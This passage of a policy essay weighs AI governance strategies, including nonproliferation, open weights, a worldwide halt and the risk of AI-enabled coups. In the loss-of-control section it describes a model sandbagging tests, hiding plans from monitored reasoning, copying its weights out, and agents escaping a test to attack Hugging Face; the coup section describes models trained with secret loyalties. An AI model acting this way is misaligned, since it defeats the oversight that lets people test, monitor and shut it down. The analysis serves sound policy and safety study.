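### Shared flaws and outside scrutiny

In favor of many developers, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation would reduce competition, so more products would depend on each model and a single vulnerability in a model would expose every product that relies on it. They compare this to the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

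Suppose every hospital in a country used the same model to check prescriptions. A hidden fault involving one drug would cause the same mistake everywhere, and a doctor who checked with another hospital's system would get the same wrong answer. If the hospitals were split evenly among ten independent models, a fault in one model would affect about a tenth of the hospitals, and doctors might discover it because the other systems gave different answers.

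Models from thirty developers may still share flaws, because the developers train on much of the same text and some may have distilled their models from the same few American ones. If thousands of companies build on the same open-weight model, they can also all inherit its flaws. Wide access therefore protects against shared flaws only if the models differ and users choose different ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider restriction brittle, since a single theft of weights can defeat it. Adding developers would make at least one theft more likely. If each had a 5% chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 14% for three developers and 79% for thirty. But wide access reduces the damage from each theft, because the thief gains less of an advantage over others and defenders have probably already dealt with similar models.

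Another reason to want more developers is that more researchers could scrutinize the models. When only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their own researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Someone with the weights can examine a model's internal activity, or fine-tune it to see whether its safeguards survive. An outsider with an ordinary account can do little more than send it prompts. A government could require a few licensed developers to give independent researchers deeper access, but somebody would have to choose those researchers, and researchers who published embarrassing findings could lose their access.

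If scrutiny makes each developer safer, it could cancel out the risk from greater numbers. The last two rows of this table compare three closely held projects with thirty well-scrutinised ones, again using invented probabilities:

| Developers | Yearly chance of catastrophe for each | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 14% |

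If each of n developers has a small chance p of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is roughly n × p. Thirty developers are therefore as safe as three only if each is about ten times safer. Outside testers find faults that companies miss, as SecureBio's results for Astra suggest, but this falls far short of showing that outside testing cuts the risk of catastrophe tenfold.

All four rows assume that failures are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures may be correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. In the extreme case, thirty developers with a 1% risk each would all fail in the same year or not at all. The yearly chance of a catastrophe would then be 1% instead of 26%, but no system would be left to help with the response. For a given p, correlation makes catastrophes rarer but worse. The formula doesn't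 capture the added severity because it measures only how likely a catastrophe is.

### If the danger is loss of control

Deployment controls assume that a developer can test a system, watch it in use and switch it off. An AI system that pursued its own aims might undermine all three. It might deliberately underperform in tests, as Astra did undetected when OpenAI's researchers pushed it to. It might leave incriminating plans out of the reasoning that a monitor reads. If it copied its weights to computers elsewhere, shutting down all of the developer's servers would not stop it.

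Toner says her case against nonproliferation does not cover this danger, and her point about falling costs does not apply to limits on the frontier. She considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can train at the frontier. She also doubts that chip firmware could be used to stop terrorists, but sees some promise in using it to verify agreements between the United States and China. She doubts that society could cope with several new threats and a risk of losing control within a few years, even if it used its adaptation buffers well.

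Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They call it speculative because the true risk may be zero, and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and better measurements resolved the question. The chance of a nuclear war, by contrast, depends on events that have yet to happen, so further observation is unlikely to remove the doubt. In the meantime, they would not use estimates of the probability of misalignment to justify restrictions, because there are no similar past events to base those estimates on.

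They also have reasons for thinking the risk is low. Organisations usually give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had gained power, but they see deception as an engineering problem, because developers can look inside a model and advances in AI also improve the detection of deception. Beyond that, they rely mainly on the downstream defences they recommend against human attackers.

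The AI Futures Project disputes this at several points. It argues that people already use AI for important decisions without any gradual trial. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this happened largely without their institutions' involvement. So a faulty system might not have to pass the earlier tests that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to catch it.

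The reply also questions whether ordinary security can contain a system much more capable than people. Good passwords and spam filters work because most attackers have limited skill and money. An organisation that expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service also checks the loyalty of its own staff, because a determined and capable enemy will get past technical barriers. On this view, developers of very advanced AI have to make sure the system has no hostile aims in the first place. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and access limits can work on systems of roughly human ability, and that they could allow time to find something better.

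Finally, the reply rejects the idea that speculative risks belong in a special category. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave tenfold different estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. The reply compares Narayanan and Kapoor's position to that of some people in early 2020 who thought a Covid pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as easily outside China.

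Not knowing whether a danger is real is no reason to act as if it isn't. The Covid comparison is an imperfect illustration of this, because it was chosen with hindsight and pandemics, unlike AI takeovers, had happened before. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for the uncertainty. They concede that some measures they favour, such as open release, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

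Each side can cite the events of July 2026. Nobody had decided to trust OpenAI's agents with access to Hugging Face's systems. The agents got out of a test, so the gradual vetting that Narayanan and Kapoor describe couldn't have protected Hugging Face. But people discovered and contained the attack, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a normal technology to fail. The incident doesn't show what would happen with a system far more capable than its operators.

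The risk of losing control of AI generally strengthens the case for few developers. A new developer can equip defenders as well as attackers, which offsets some of the added risk of misuse, but not if one uncontrolled system could overwhelm every defence. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe a related danger from wide access. Smaller states and armed groups at war might deploy systems before making them safe, or use them to replace officials in failing institutions. The paper calls this the most speculative of the dangers it examines, and it depends on these states and groups obtaining highly capable models.

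Narayanan and Kapoor think central control could make a catastrophe more likely. A developer that doesn't trust its users to make safety decisions may leave those decisions to the AI system, and give it more autonomy and more access to sensitive data so that it can make them well. They argue that this creates the kind of powerful system that nonproliferation is supposed to prevent. The warning applies more to safeguards that need such powers, such as a chatbot that reads a user's search history to judge their intent, than to those that don't, such as a classifier that blocks exploit code.

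The number of developers matters less if the risk from each one is very high. Suppose every attempt to build a superintelligence had a 50% chance of ending in disaster. With three developers, the chance of disaster would be about 88%, but with only one it would still be 50%. Someone who believes the risk is that high will not be satisfied with a shorter list of permitted developers.

### A halt that binds everyone

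The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, holds in its *Summary* (2026) that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is a catastrophe. On this premise, it makes no difference whether the builder is a careful company, a government or one of thirty competitors.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways in which the world might handle advanced AI. "Light-Touch" means private development with little government involvement, much as in 2025. In a "US National Project", the American government would race to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Under "Threat of Sabotage", states would hold one another back much as in the deterrence proposal of Hendrycks and colleagues. The remaining option is a worldwide halt. They rate the dangers of each as follows:

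| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light-Touch** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **US National Project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Threat of Sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| **Halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The first two rows show why Barnett and Scher reject both strategies. Under Light-Touch, companies would race one another, and somebody would probably release the weights of a very capable model. They doubt that better defences would be enough, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against. A national project would keep models away from terrorists, so they rate its risk of misuse as low. But it would start an arms race, might provoke a war and would do little to solve the problem of control. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who already favour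 a halt, and they presumably assume that countries would comply with one when they rate its risks as low.

They want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier development if governments chose to, rather than halt it immediately. A halt would last until researchers could justify confidence that progress was safe, which might take decades.

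*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides an example draft of the agreement this would need. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and verifies compliance by tracking chips and checking their use, much as in the treaty Barnett describes. Current, safe applications of AI would remain available. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body to do the monitoring.

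The agreement would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Without this ban, more efficient training methods would soon make the limit on training ineffective. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that new methods could weaken it.

One objection is that countries outside the agreement could race ahead. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect such attempts even if some countries didn't take part. That is plausible for a small country that has to import its chips, but much less plausible for a large state with its own chip industry. The argument also weakens for all countries as training becomes cheaper.

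A Washington Free Beacon opinion piece against pausing AI questions whether treaties of this kind work. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was created, and four more have acquired them since. The piece argues that American military protection did more than the treaty to stop others. One could fairly call four new nuclear powers in more than half a century a success, but a halt would have to work considerably better than that, because on MIRI's premise even one successful violation could be fatal.

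The same piece argues that it is too late for restriction, because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. This is a good argument against relying on a treaty to prevent hacking, but it has little bearing on a halt to the development of systems that nobody has built yet.

A ban on research would be harder to enforce than a ban on large clusters, because a person working on a new training method may need only a few chips. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. Enforcement could also mean restricting what scientists study and publish, which democracies have rarely done outside secret weapons programmes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. MIRI's premise is such a belief,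 at least for now. Whether people think the restriction is worth decades of delay to medicines and other benefits will depend on whether they accept that premise.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues note that when a plan needs everyone's consent, the member who values it least can block it, as permanent members of the UN Security Council have often done. If the United States and China led a halt, either could prevent it from starting. If ending it also required both to agree, either could prolong it long after most researchers thought it safe to resume.

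The most immediate obstacle is a lack of political will, which Scher and colleagues still acknowledged when the agreement appeared in a conference volume in July 2026. If that changed, the body enforcing the halt would need the authority to inspect and shut down large data centres anywhere in the world. It could abuse that authority, and Barnett and Scher rate the danger of a lasting bad regime as medium even under the halt they favour.

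## Which strategy concentrates power, and in whose hands?

An international body that could shut down any large data centre would be very powerful even if it never trained a model. Arguments about concentrated power in AI often treat it as one thing, but it has at least three parts, which different organisations can hold:

- the power to build frontier models;
- the power to decide who may use them, and for what;
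- the power to see what users do with them.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, decides who qualifies for the less restricted tiers and monitors accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic had built Fable 5 and could see how customers used it, but the Commerce Department decided who could have access. When a hosting company downloads DeepSeek's weights and sells access to the model, the host chooses the customers and can read their requests, while DeepSeek can do neither.

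Controlling access to a model gives a company more power when customers have fewer alternatives. A bank that OpenAI turns away loses little if another company sells an equally good model. If no other company does, OpenAI's decision may determine whether the bank finds its software flaws before criminals do. Nonproliferation reduces the number of companies building such models, so each decision about who may use them matters more.

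### How concentrated is AI in 2026?

Training a frontier model costs the same whether ten people or a billion use it. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. A developer with 600 million customers could recover the 2028 sum by earning $11 from each, while a rival with 60 million would need $110 from each. Abecassis and colleagues think these costs tend to produce a natural monopoly.

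The tendency has not yet produced a monopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all build their own models in the United States, and Chinese open-weight models have tended to match American ones within months. This competition limits what anyone can charge for last year's capabilities, but it helps customers who need the newest ones much less. In the spring of 2026, a company that wanted the best AI help finding software flaws had to get it from Anthropic or OpenAI.

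Market power also affects AI companies' suppliers. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call many deals between AI companies and news publishers exploitative, because each publisher bargains alone with a much stronger partner. They suggest mandatory negotiation supervised by a regulator. A policy that left only two or three builders would give publishers even fewer buyers.

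The United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to Abecassis and colleagues. These shares are rough. The underlying dataset of AI supercomputers lists 231,000 H100-equivalents for China, less than a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate, so it must miss a great deal. But Epoch AI's count by owner puts China's share below 15%.

Leaders can also fund further development from revenue that followers lack, as Abecassis and colleagues note, and they can raise more from investors. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 brought in $81.3 billion, the most any listing has raised, according to the Romanian newspaper report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (Adevărul, 2026). Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading cluster will cost about $5.7 billion in 2026, so the listing could pay for about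 fourteen of them.

### Countries that cannot build

Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness for countries other than the United States and China. A country that adopts foreign models gives the supplier's government ways to hurt it, such as copying sensitive data, degrading the service or withholding the best capabilities. It can escape this pressure by avoiding foreign models, but may then fall behind economically and militarily. Seven months after the memo appeared, the Commerce Department's June directive cut off access for customers in allied countries along with everyone else.

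Some governments have looked for an option between the two. Britain tests models such as Mythos Preview early, so it knows what is coming, but it has no right to keep using them. The European Union is investing in hardware and plans to have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

A country could also rely on open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. Abecassis and colleagues accept that this may be enough for many businesses but doubt it would be enough for defence or critical infrastructure. Licences can restrict use, and Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military applications. Abecassis and colleagues also expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases as the models become more dangerous, which would leave countries that depend on open models further behind.

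Abecassis and colleagues propose instead that middle powers build frontier models together, as several European countries did with aircraft at Airbus. The five planned sites would have at least 500,000 chips between them, more than three times the 145,000 H100s needed for a 100-day frontier-scale training run. But the partnership would also need chips for experiments and for serving users, and the frontier will have advanced by the time the sites open. They concede that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

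Their case on talent is weaker than it looks. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who grew up in Europe or India and have spent their careers in California, many of whom may not want to move back.

The partnership would still depend on chips that American companies design, and the US government could refuse to license their export. This is a milder dependence than renting a model. A chip already in a German data centre keeps working after a dispute with the US government, unless its firmware needs regular permission to run, as some nonproliferation plans would require.

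### How a small group could seize power

The most serious worry is that people with capabilities nobody else has would use them to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, might do this in an established democracy. Coups have always needed other people's cooperation, and the paper's argument starts there. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow planned to have elite troops storm the Russian parliament building, but key commanders refused to take part and the coup collapsed within three days.

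An example with invented numbers shows why cooperation matters. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has an 80% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 join is about 1% (0.8²⁰). If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to about 33% (0.8⁵). Real commanders watch one another and may switch sides together, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

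Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for cooperation or overcome resistance:

- **Replacing people.** Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, leak it or carry it out slowly. A president or general who replaces them with AI systems loyal only to the person at the top no longer has to persuade them.
- **Hidden loyalties.** The head of an AI project could train a model to serve them secretly. The model might pass an army's security tests and turn on its operators later. If the developer used it to help build later models, those could inherit the loyalty.
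- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might control a model far better than any other at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or hacking. They could use it to gain influence and weaken opponents until a coup became possible.

These could work together. Executives with exclusive access to advanced AI might use it to win military contracts, supply the army with secretly loyal systems and wait until those systems had replaced enough soldiers. Stix and colleagues warn that outsiders might not notice power building up inside a company, where much of this preparation could take place.

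The argument depends on AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials without human help, and no country has an army or civil service that could run on such systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to hand over important work slowly, which would leave people time to object. Exclusive access requires less new technology, because developers already use their strongest models before outsiders can. But rivals have so far been close behind, and a lead of a few months in hacking falls far short of control of a state.

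Nonproliferation would make exclusive access to advanced AI more likely by removing rival developers. If many developers could build it, more people would have the means to try to seize power, but their opponents would have comparable tools.

### Are a few projects easier to oversee?

Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that a government could station inspectors at three large projects but not at three hundred small ones. This is a good reply if the danger comes from a company, but it is much less reassuring if the danger comes from the government, because a president who wanted to misuse a national project could replace the inspectors.

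One remedy is to divide authority. A project could require several people to approve any change to a model's training or any very large internal computing job. Courts and legislatures could have technical staff and AI systems of their own, so that the executive isn't better advised than the institutions meant to restrain it. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier capabilities among several independent groups and buying AI for critical government systems from more than one supplier. But the strictest form of nonproliferation permits only one project in a country, which leaves no second supplier and so removes one of the better protections against abuse.

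Narayanan and Kapoor also want to divide regulatory power among several agencies, ideally competing ones, rather than give it all to one. They call this polycentricity. Several agencies are harder for one company or politician to capture, although a developer may try to choose the most lenient regulator.

Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a group led by researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. So auditors probably need far more access than a customer has. Even that access may not be enough if a project falsifies its records, which the researchers did not do here.

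Multinational ownership would give each member government a reason to watch the others. A leader would find it harder to dismiss inspectors from another country, and the members could require a joint vote before anyone used the model for military purposes. But the owners could still use their joint monopoly against nonmember countries. A project that needs every member's consent may also be too slow to respond to an emergency.

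### Choosing, watching and cutting off users

Deployment controls leave more companies free to build, but they give power to whoever runs them. OpenAI decides who is trustworthy enough for Daybreak, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing. Officials are gaining a share of this power through the choice of early partners under Trump's June executive order and through the Commerce Secretary's list for Mythos 5.

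Monitoring gives the developer knowledge as well as control. A utility that asks a model to look for flaws in its pumps reveals where the pumps are vulnerable. A law firm's requests may show what its client is planning. Someone at the developer could misuse records of these requests, a hacker could steal them, and a government could demand them.

The same tools can serve other purposes. Changing only the training examples could turn a classifier that flags questions about pathogens into one that flags plans for a protest.

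A developer that hosts its model can immediately cut off a criminal who uses it. This is one of the main safety advantages of hosting, but the developer can use the same power to cut off a competitor or a critic.

These powers would be harder to abuse if companies published their admission rules, gave reasons for refusals and allowed appeals to someone outside the company. It would also help if the law limited how long developers keep records and required officials to get a warrant before seeing them. But these protections can conflict. A company that keeps no records may be unable to explain why it blocked somebody, as OpenAI has found with its zero-retention customers. Detailed reasons would also help attackers learn how to avoid detection. Competition is a simpler protection, because a customer with another good supplier needs the first company's permission much less.

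### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US government fought over who decides what a model may be used for. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use."

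On 3 March, after negotiations failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic's Claude models were a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

According to Anthropic's (2026) appeals court brief, Hegseth relied on two laws, which led to two lawsuits. One of the laws covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under that law and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which gave little sign that it feared sabotage. She wrote that national security is "not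 a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. The restrictions under this law therefore remain in force despite the California ruling, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

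The Pentagon has a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the board of an AI company, and a commander needs to know in advance what a weapon will do. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. It also quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

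But the department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else without designating Anthropic a security risk. The court answered that ending the contract while citing the same security concerns would have been just as stigmatizing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority's reading would let the government threaten any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. The National Law Review makes a similar point about ordinary software companies, many of which can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

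The ruling is also relevant to the risk of coups. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow rules against misuse, whoever gives the orders. A model that refuses to help with mass surveillance is a modest version of this. If governments can exclude suppliers for building in such refusals, developers will have less reason to include them. The ruling does not force Anthropic to remove its limits, but the Pentagon can turn to a developer with fewer objections. Competition among developers protects ordinary customers from a developer's power, but it also weakens a developer's ability to restrain the state. A limit that Congress wrote into law would apply to all developers.

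Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business. Its stock market listing showed that it is large enough to carry on, but a smaller company might have given in. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

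### Do open weights disperse power?

Open weights remove much of a developer's power over users. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware doesn't have to ask for access, and the developer can't read their requests or shut the model off. A journalist under a hostile government may value this independence greatly, and it lets a small country keep a service running through a trade dispute.

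Open models spread the power to build AI much less than the power to use it. Users can alter the model they have, but they still depend on a few companies to release the next one, and even a champion of open models can change course, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Many people will also find it easier to use an open model through a hosting company, which can log and refuse requests much as OpenAI does.

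When a model's weights are published, those with more chips can make more use of them. Suppose a model needs a server with eight H100s. At $25,000 each, the chips alone cost $200,000. A company with 100,000 chips can do 12,500 times as much work with the model as an organisation with one server. It can also let the model reason longer on each problem, which may produce better answers. If AI can do valuable work without much human help, publishing the weights may shift power from the builders of models to the owners of chips, though these are often the same companies.

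Open weights benefit attackers and governments as well as citizens. A state that wants AI for mass surveillance can download an open model without negotiating with a developer that might refuse. Open weights therefore remove a check on the state as well as a source of corporate power.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposes to deal with this by changing which technologies people develop. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and the *d* can stand for defence, decentralisation or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filtering, secure software and tools that help people judge information online. He thinks societies stay freer where defence has the advantage, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

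Buterin is particularly worried about a single group controlling advanced AI. In nine Twitter polls, he asked whether people would prefer a named group to have a monopoly on it or a ten-year delay for everyone. Most respondents chose the delay in every poll. His followers are not a representative sample, but the answers suggest that some people who dislike restrictions on technology would accept one that applies equally to everyone.

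The main attraction of his approach is that nobody has to decide who deserves access. Clean indoor air protects people whether or not a government trusts them. But many tools can help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps whoever uses it first. Better defences against pathogens also don't stop a government from misusing AI against its own citizens. Encryption and other privacy tools help protect citizens from that misuse, but they can't replace soldiers who refuse an illegal order.

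Buterin also accepts that defence might not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he favours legal liability for harm and, if that is too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. One set of signatures would work for every chip, so the signers could not switch off one country's chips and leave another's running.

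This design would still give the signers a veto over much of the world's computing, and a state that made its own chips could leave out the lock. But it separates the power to stop AI from the power to choose favourites, which most licensing schemes combine.

### Four regimes compared

The table compares four simplified regimes. Real policies mix them, and the checks in the last column work only if someone independent enough enforces them.

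| Regime | Who gains power | Over whom | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One national project** | The head of government and the project's managers | Political opponents, citizens and all other countries | Several people's approval for changes to training; courts and legislators with their own technical staff; audits for hidden loyalties |
| **One multinational project** | The member governments and the project's staff | Countries and companies outside it | Joint votes on military use; inspectors from every member; guaranteed access for non-members |
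| **Several developers with access tiers** | The developers, and officials who can order them to admit or exclude users | Customers, independent researchers and countries without frontier models | Rival suppliers; published rules and outside appeals; limits on keeping and sharing records |
| **Open weights** | Owners of large amounts of compute, and attackers whose targets have weak defences | People and institutions with little compute or security | Publicly funded compute; competition among hosting companies; technologies that favour defence |

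## Which policies make sense whichever danger proves larger?

Each of these regimes reduces some dangers by making others worse. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't solve this by compromising between the two camps, and they don't expect evidence to settle which camp is right. If the main danger is people using AI for their own ends, publishing a model's weights helps, because more defenders and competitors get the model. If the main danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, the same release could be disastrous. Restricting frontier models to a few developers has the opposite effects.

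Delaying the release of a model's weights helps much more against misuse than against loss of control. A developer that keeps a model private for a year before publishing its weights gives defenders time to prepare for misuse and still lets everyone have the model eventually. But an uncontrollable system would be just as dangerous a year later unless researchers had learned to control it in the meantime.

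### Policies that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for resilience into four groups and call the first three "no regret", meaning that they help whatever AI turns out to be:

| Group | Examples | No regret? |
|---|---|---|
| **Strengthening society in general** | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Yes |
| **Building knowledge and capacity** | Research on risks; transparency rules for developers; technical experts in government; AI literacy | Yes |
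| **Direct defences** | Early warning systems; encouraging defenders to use AI; incident reports; protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers | Yes |
| **Spreading AI and control over it** | Open model releases; AI widely available for defence; several competing regulators | No: these could make a superintelligence harder to control |

They would cautiously pursue the fourth group too, while preparing to change course.

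The last two groups both include help for defenders, but they differ in how far access extends. Project Glasswing fits the third group because Anthropic chose the partners and kept the weights. Publishing the weights of Mythos Preview so that every hospital could use it would belong in the fourth. "No regret" policies still cost money. A government can spend heavily on an early warning system that never detects an attack.

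Gathering better evidence is probably the most worthwhile policy on the list, because both camps need it. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that remarkably little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, for example, draws on news reports, so it includes only incidents that journalists covered. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on this, as well as studies designed jointly by researchers from opposing camps.

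These policies would not satisfy someone who expects humans to lose control of AI soon. Incident reports and whistleblowers might reveal that a company was training a dangerous system, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to stop the training.

### When may a state restrict AI?

Licences and bans take away freedoms, so they need a stronger justification than a research grant does. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They cite the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, and others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of these scholars and advocates thought the state was exceeding its authority, because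 its reasons for the bill convinced only people who already shared the bill's premises.

They also reject the usual way of deciding under uncertainty, which is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. Suppose a restriction costs $100 billion and would prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 10% expects the restriction to save $1 trillion and should support it, while someone who puts the chance at 0.1% expects it to save only $10 billion and should oppose it. Estimates of AI risk often differ this much, so people who make the calculation mostly end up with the opinion they started with.

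The principle is hardest to defend when the harm is irreversible. Reasonable people can reject almost any warning about an unprecedented danger until it happens, and by then it may be too late. The principle also overlooks the freedom of bystanders. A company that trains a system it might not be able to control imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and who can reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that hardly anyone, even among strong supporters of free markets, would defend a private right to buy nuclear weapons.

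But irreversible harm isn't a decisive argument for restriction. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits may be just as large, since advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that if democracies restricted research, it would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They also observe that regulations are hard to change. A government that restricts AI because some harms are irreversible should therefore make the restriction easy to reverse, for instance with an expiry date.

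The restrictions that reasonable people can reject also change with the evidence. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, dismissed most warnings about AI as hypothetical, but according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, even he conceded that the hacking risks of Mythos were "more on the real side". By mid-2026, a restriction aimed at hacking was much easier to justify to sceptics than one aimed at superintelligence. It also matters whom a rule restricts, because a duty on half a dozen very large companies takes away much less freedom than a law against downloading a model.

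### Preparing now and restricting later

Several proposals combine the two strategies by starting with light measures and adding stricter ones if the danger grows. They differ mostly in which measures governments would take first and what would justify stricter ones.

Toner would have developers briefly delay open versions of new models while governments use the adaptation buffer to prepare. Her examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. Work on defences against a dangerous capability should start when there is a clear forecast that AI will soon have it.

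She admits that the plan could fail if someone invents a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, because there would then be no buffer.

**Radical optionality.** Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, that nobody can predict how, and that competent institutions take years to build. They would start with these measures:

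- developers report safety tests and security measures to the government, and publish what is not sensitive;
- independent auditors check whether companies' safety plans are adequate and whether the companies follow them;
- Congress gives CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a basis in law and more money;
- agencies write security standards for model weights and hire more technical experts.

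Reporting would take companies little work. The Biden administration proposed a rule under which about five companies would each have emailed the Bureau of Industry and Security every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Winter and Bullock take the radical position that governments should spend almost unlimited money on such preparation, because they think even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. The argument is less convincing for staff than for money, because there are only so many experts to hire and, they report, private companies can pay orders of magnitude more than governments do.

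The greater weakness is that they don't say exactly what would justify restriction. They would act once an intolerable risk to public safety or national security became clear, but the two camps would disagree about when that had happened. By then, a dangerous model's weights might already be public. Leicht and Phillips-Robins similarly argue that if the United States runs short of compute in a crisis, it can't recall chips it has sold abroad.

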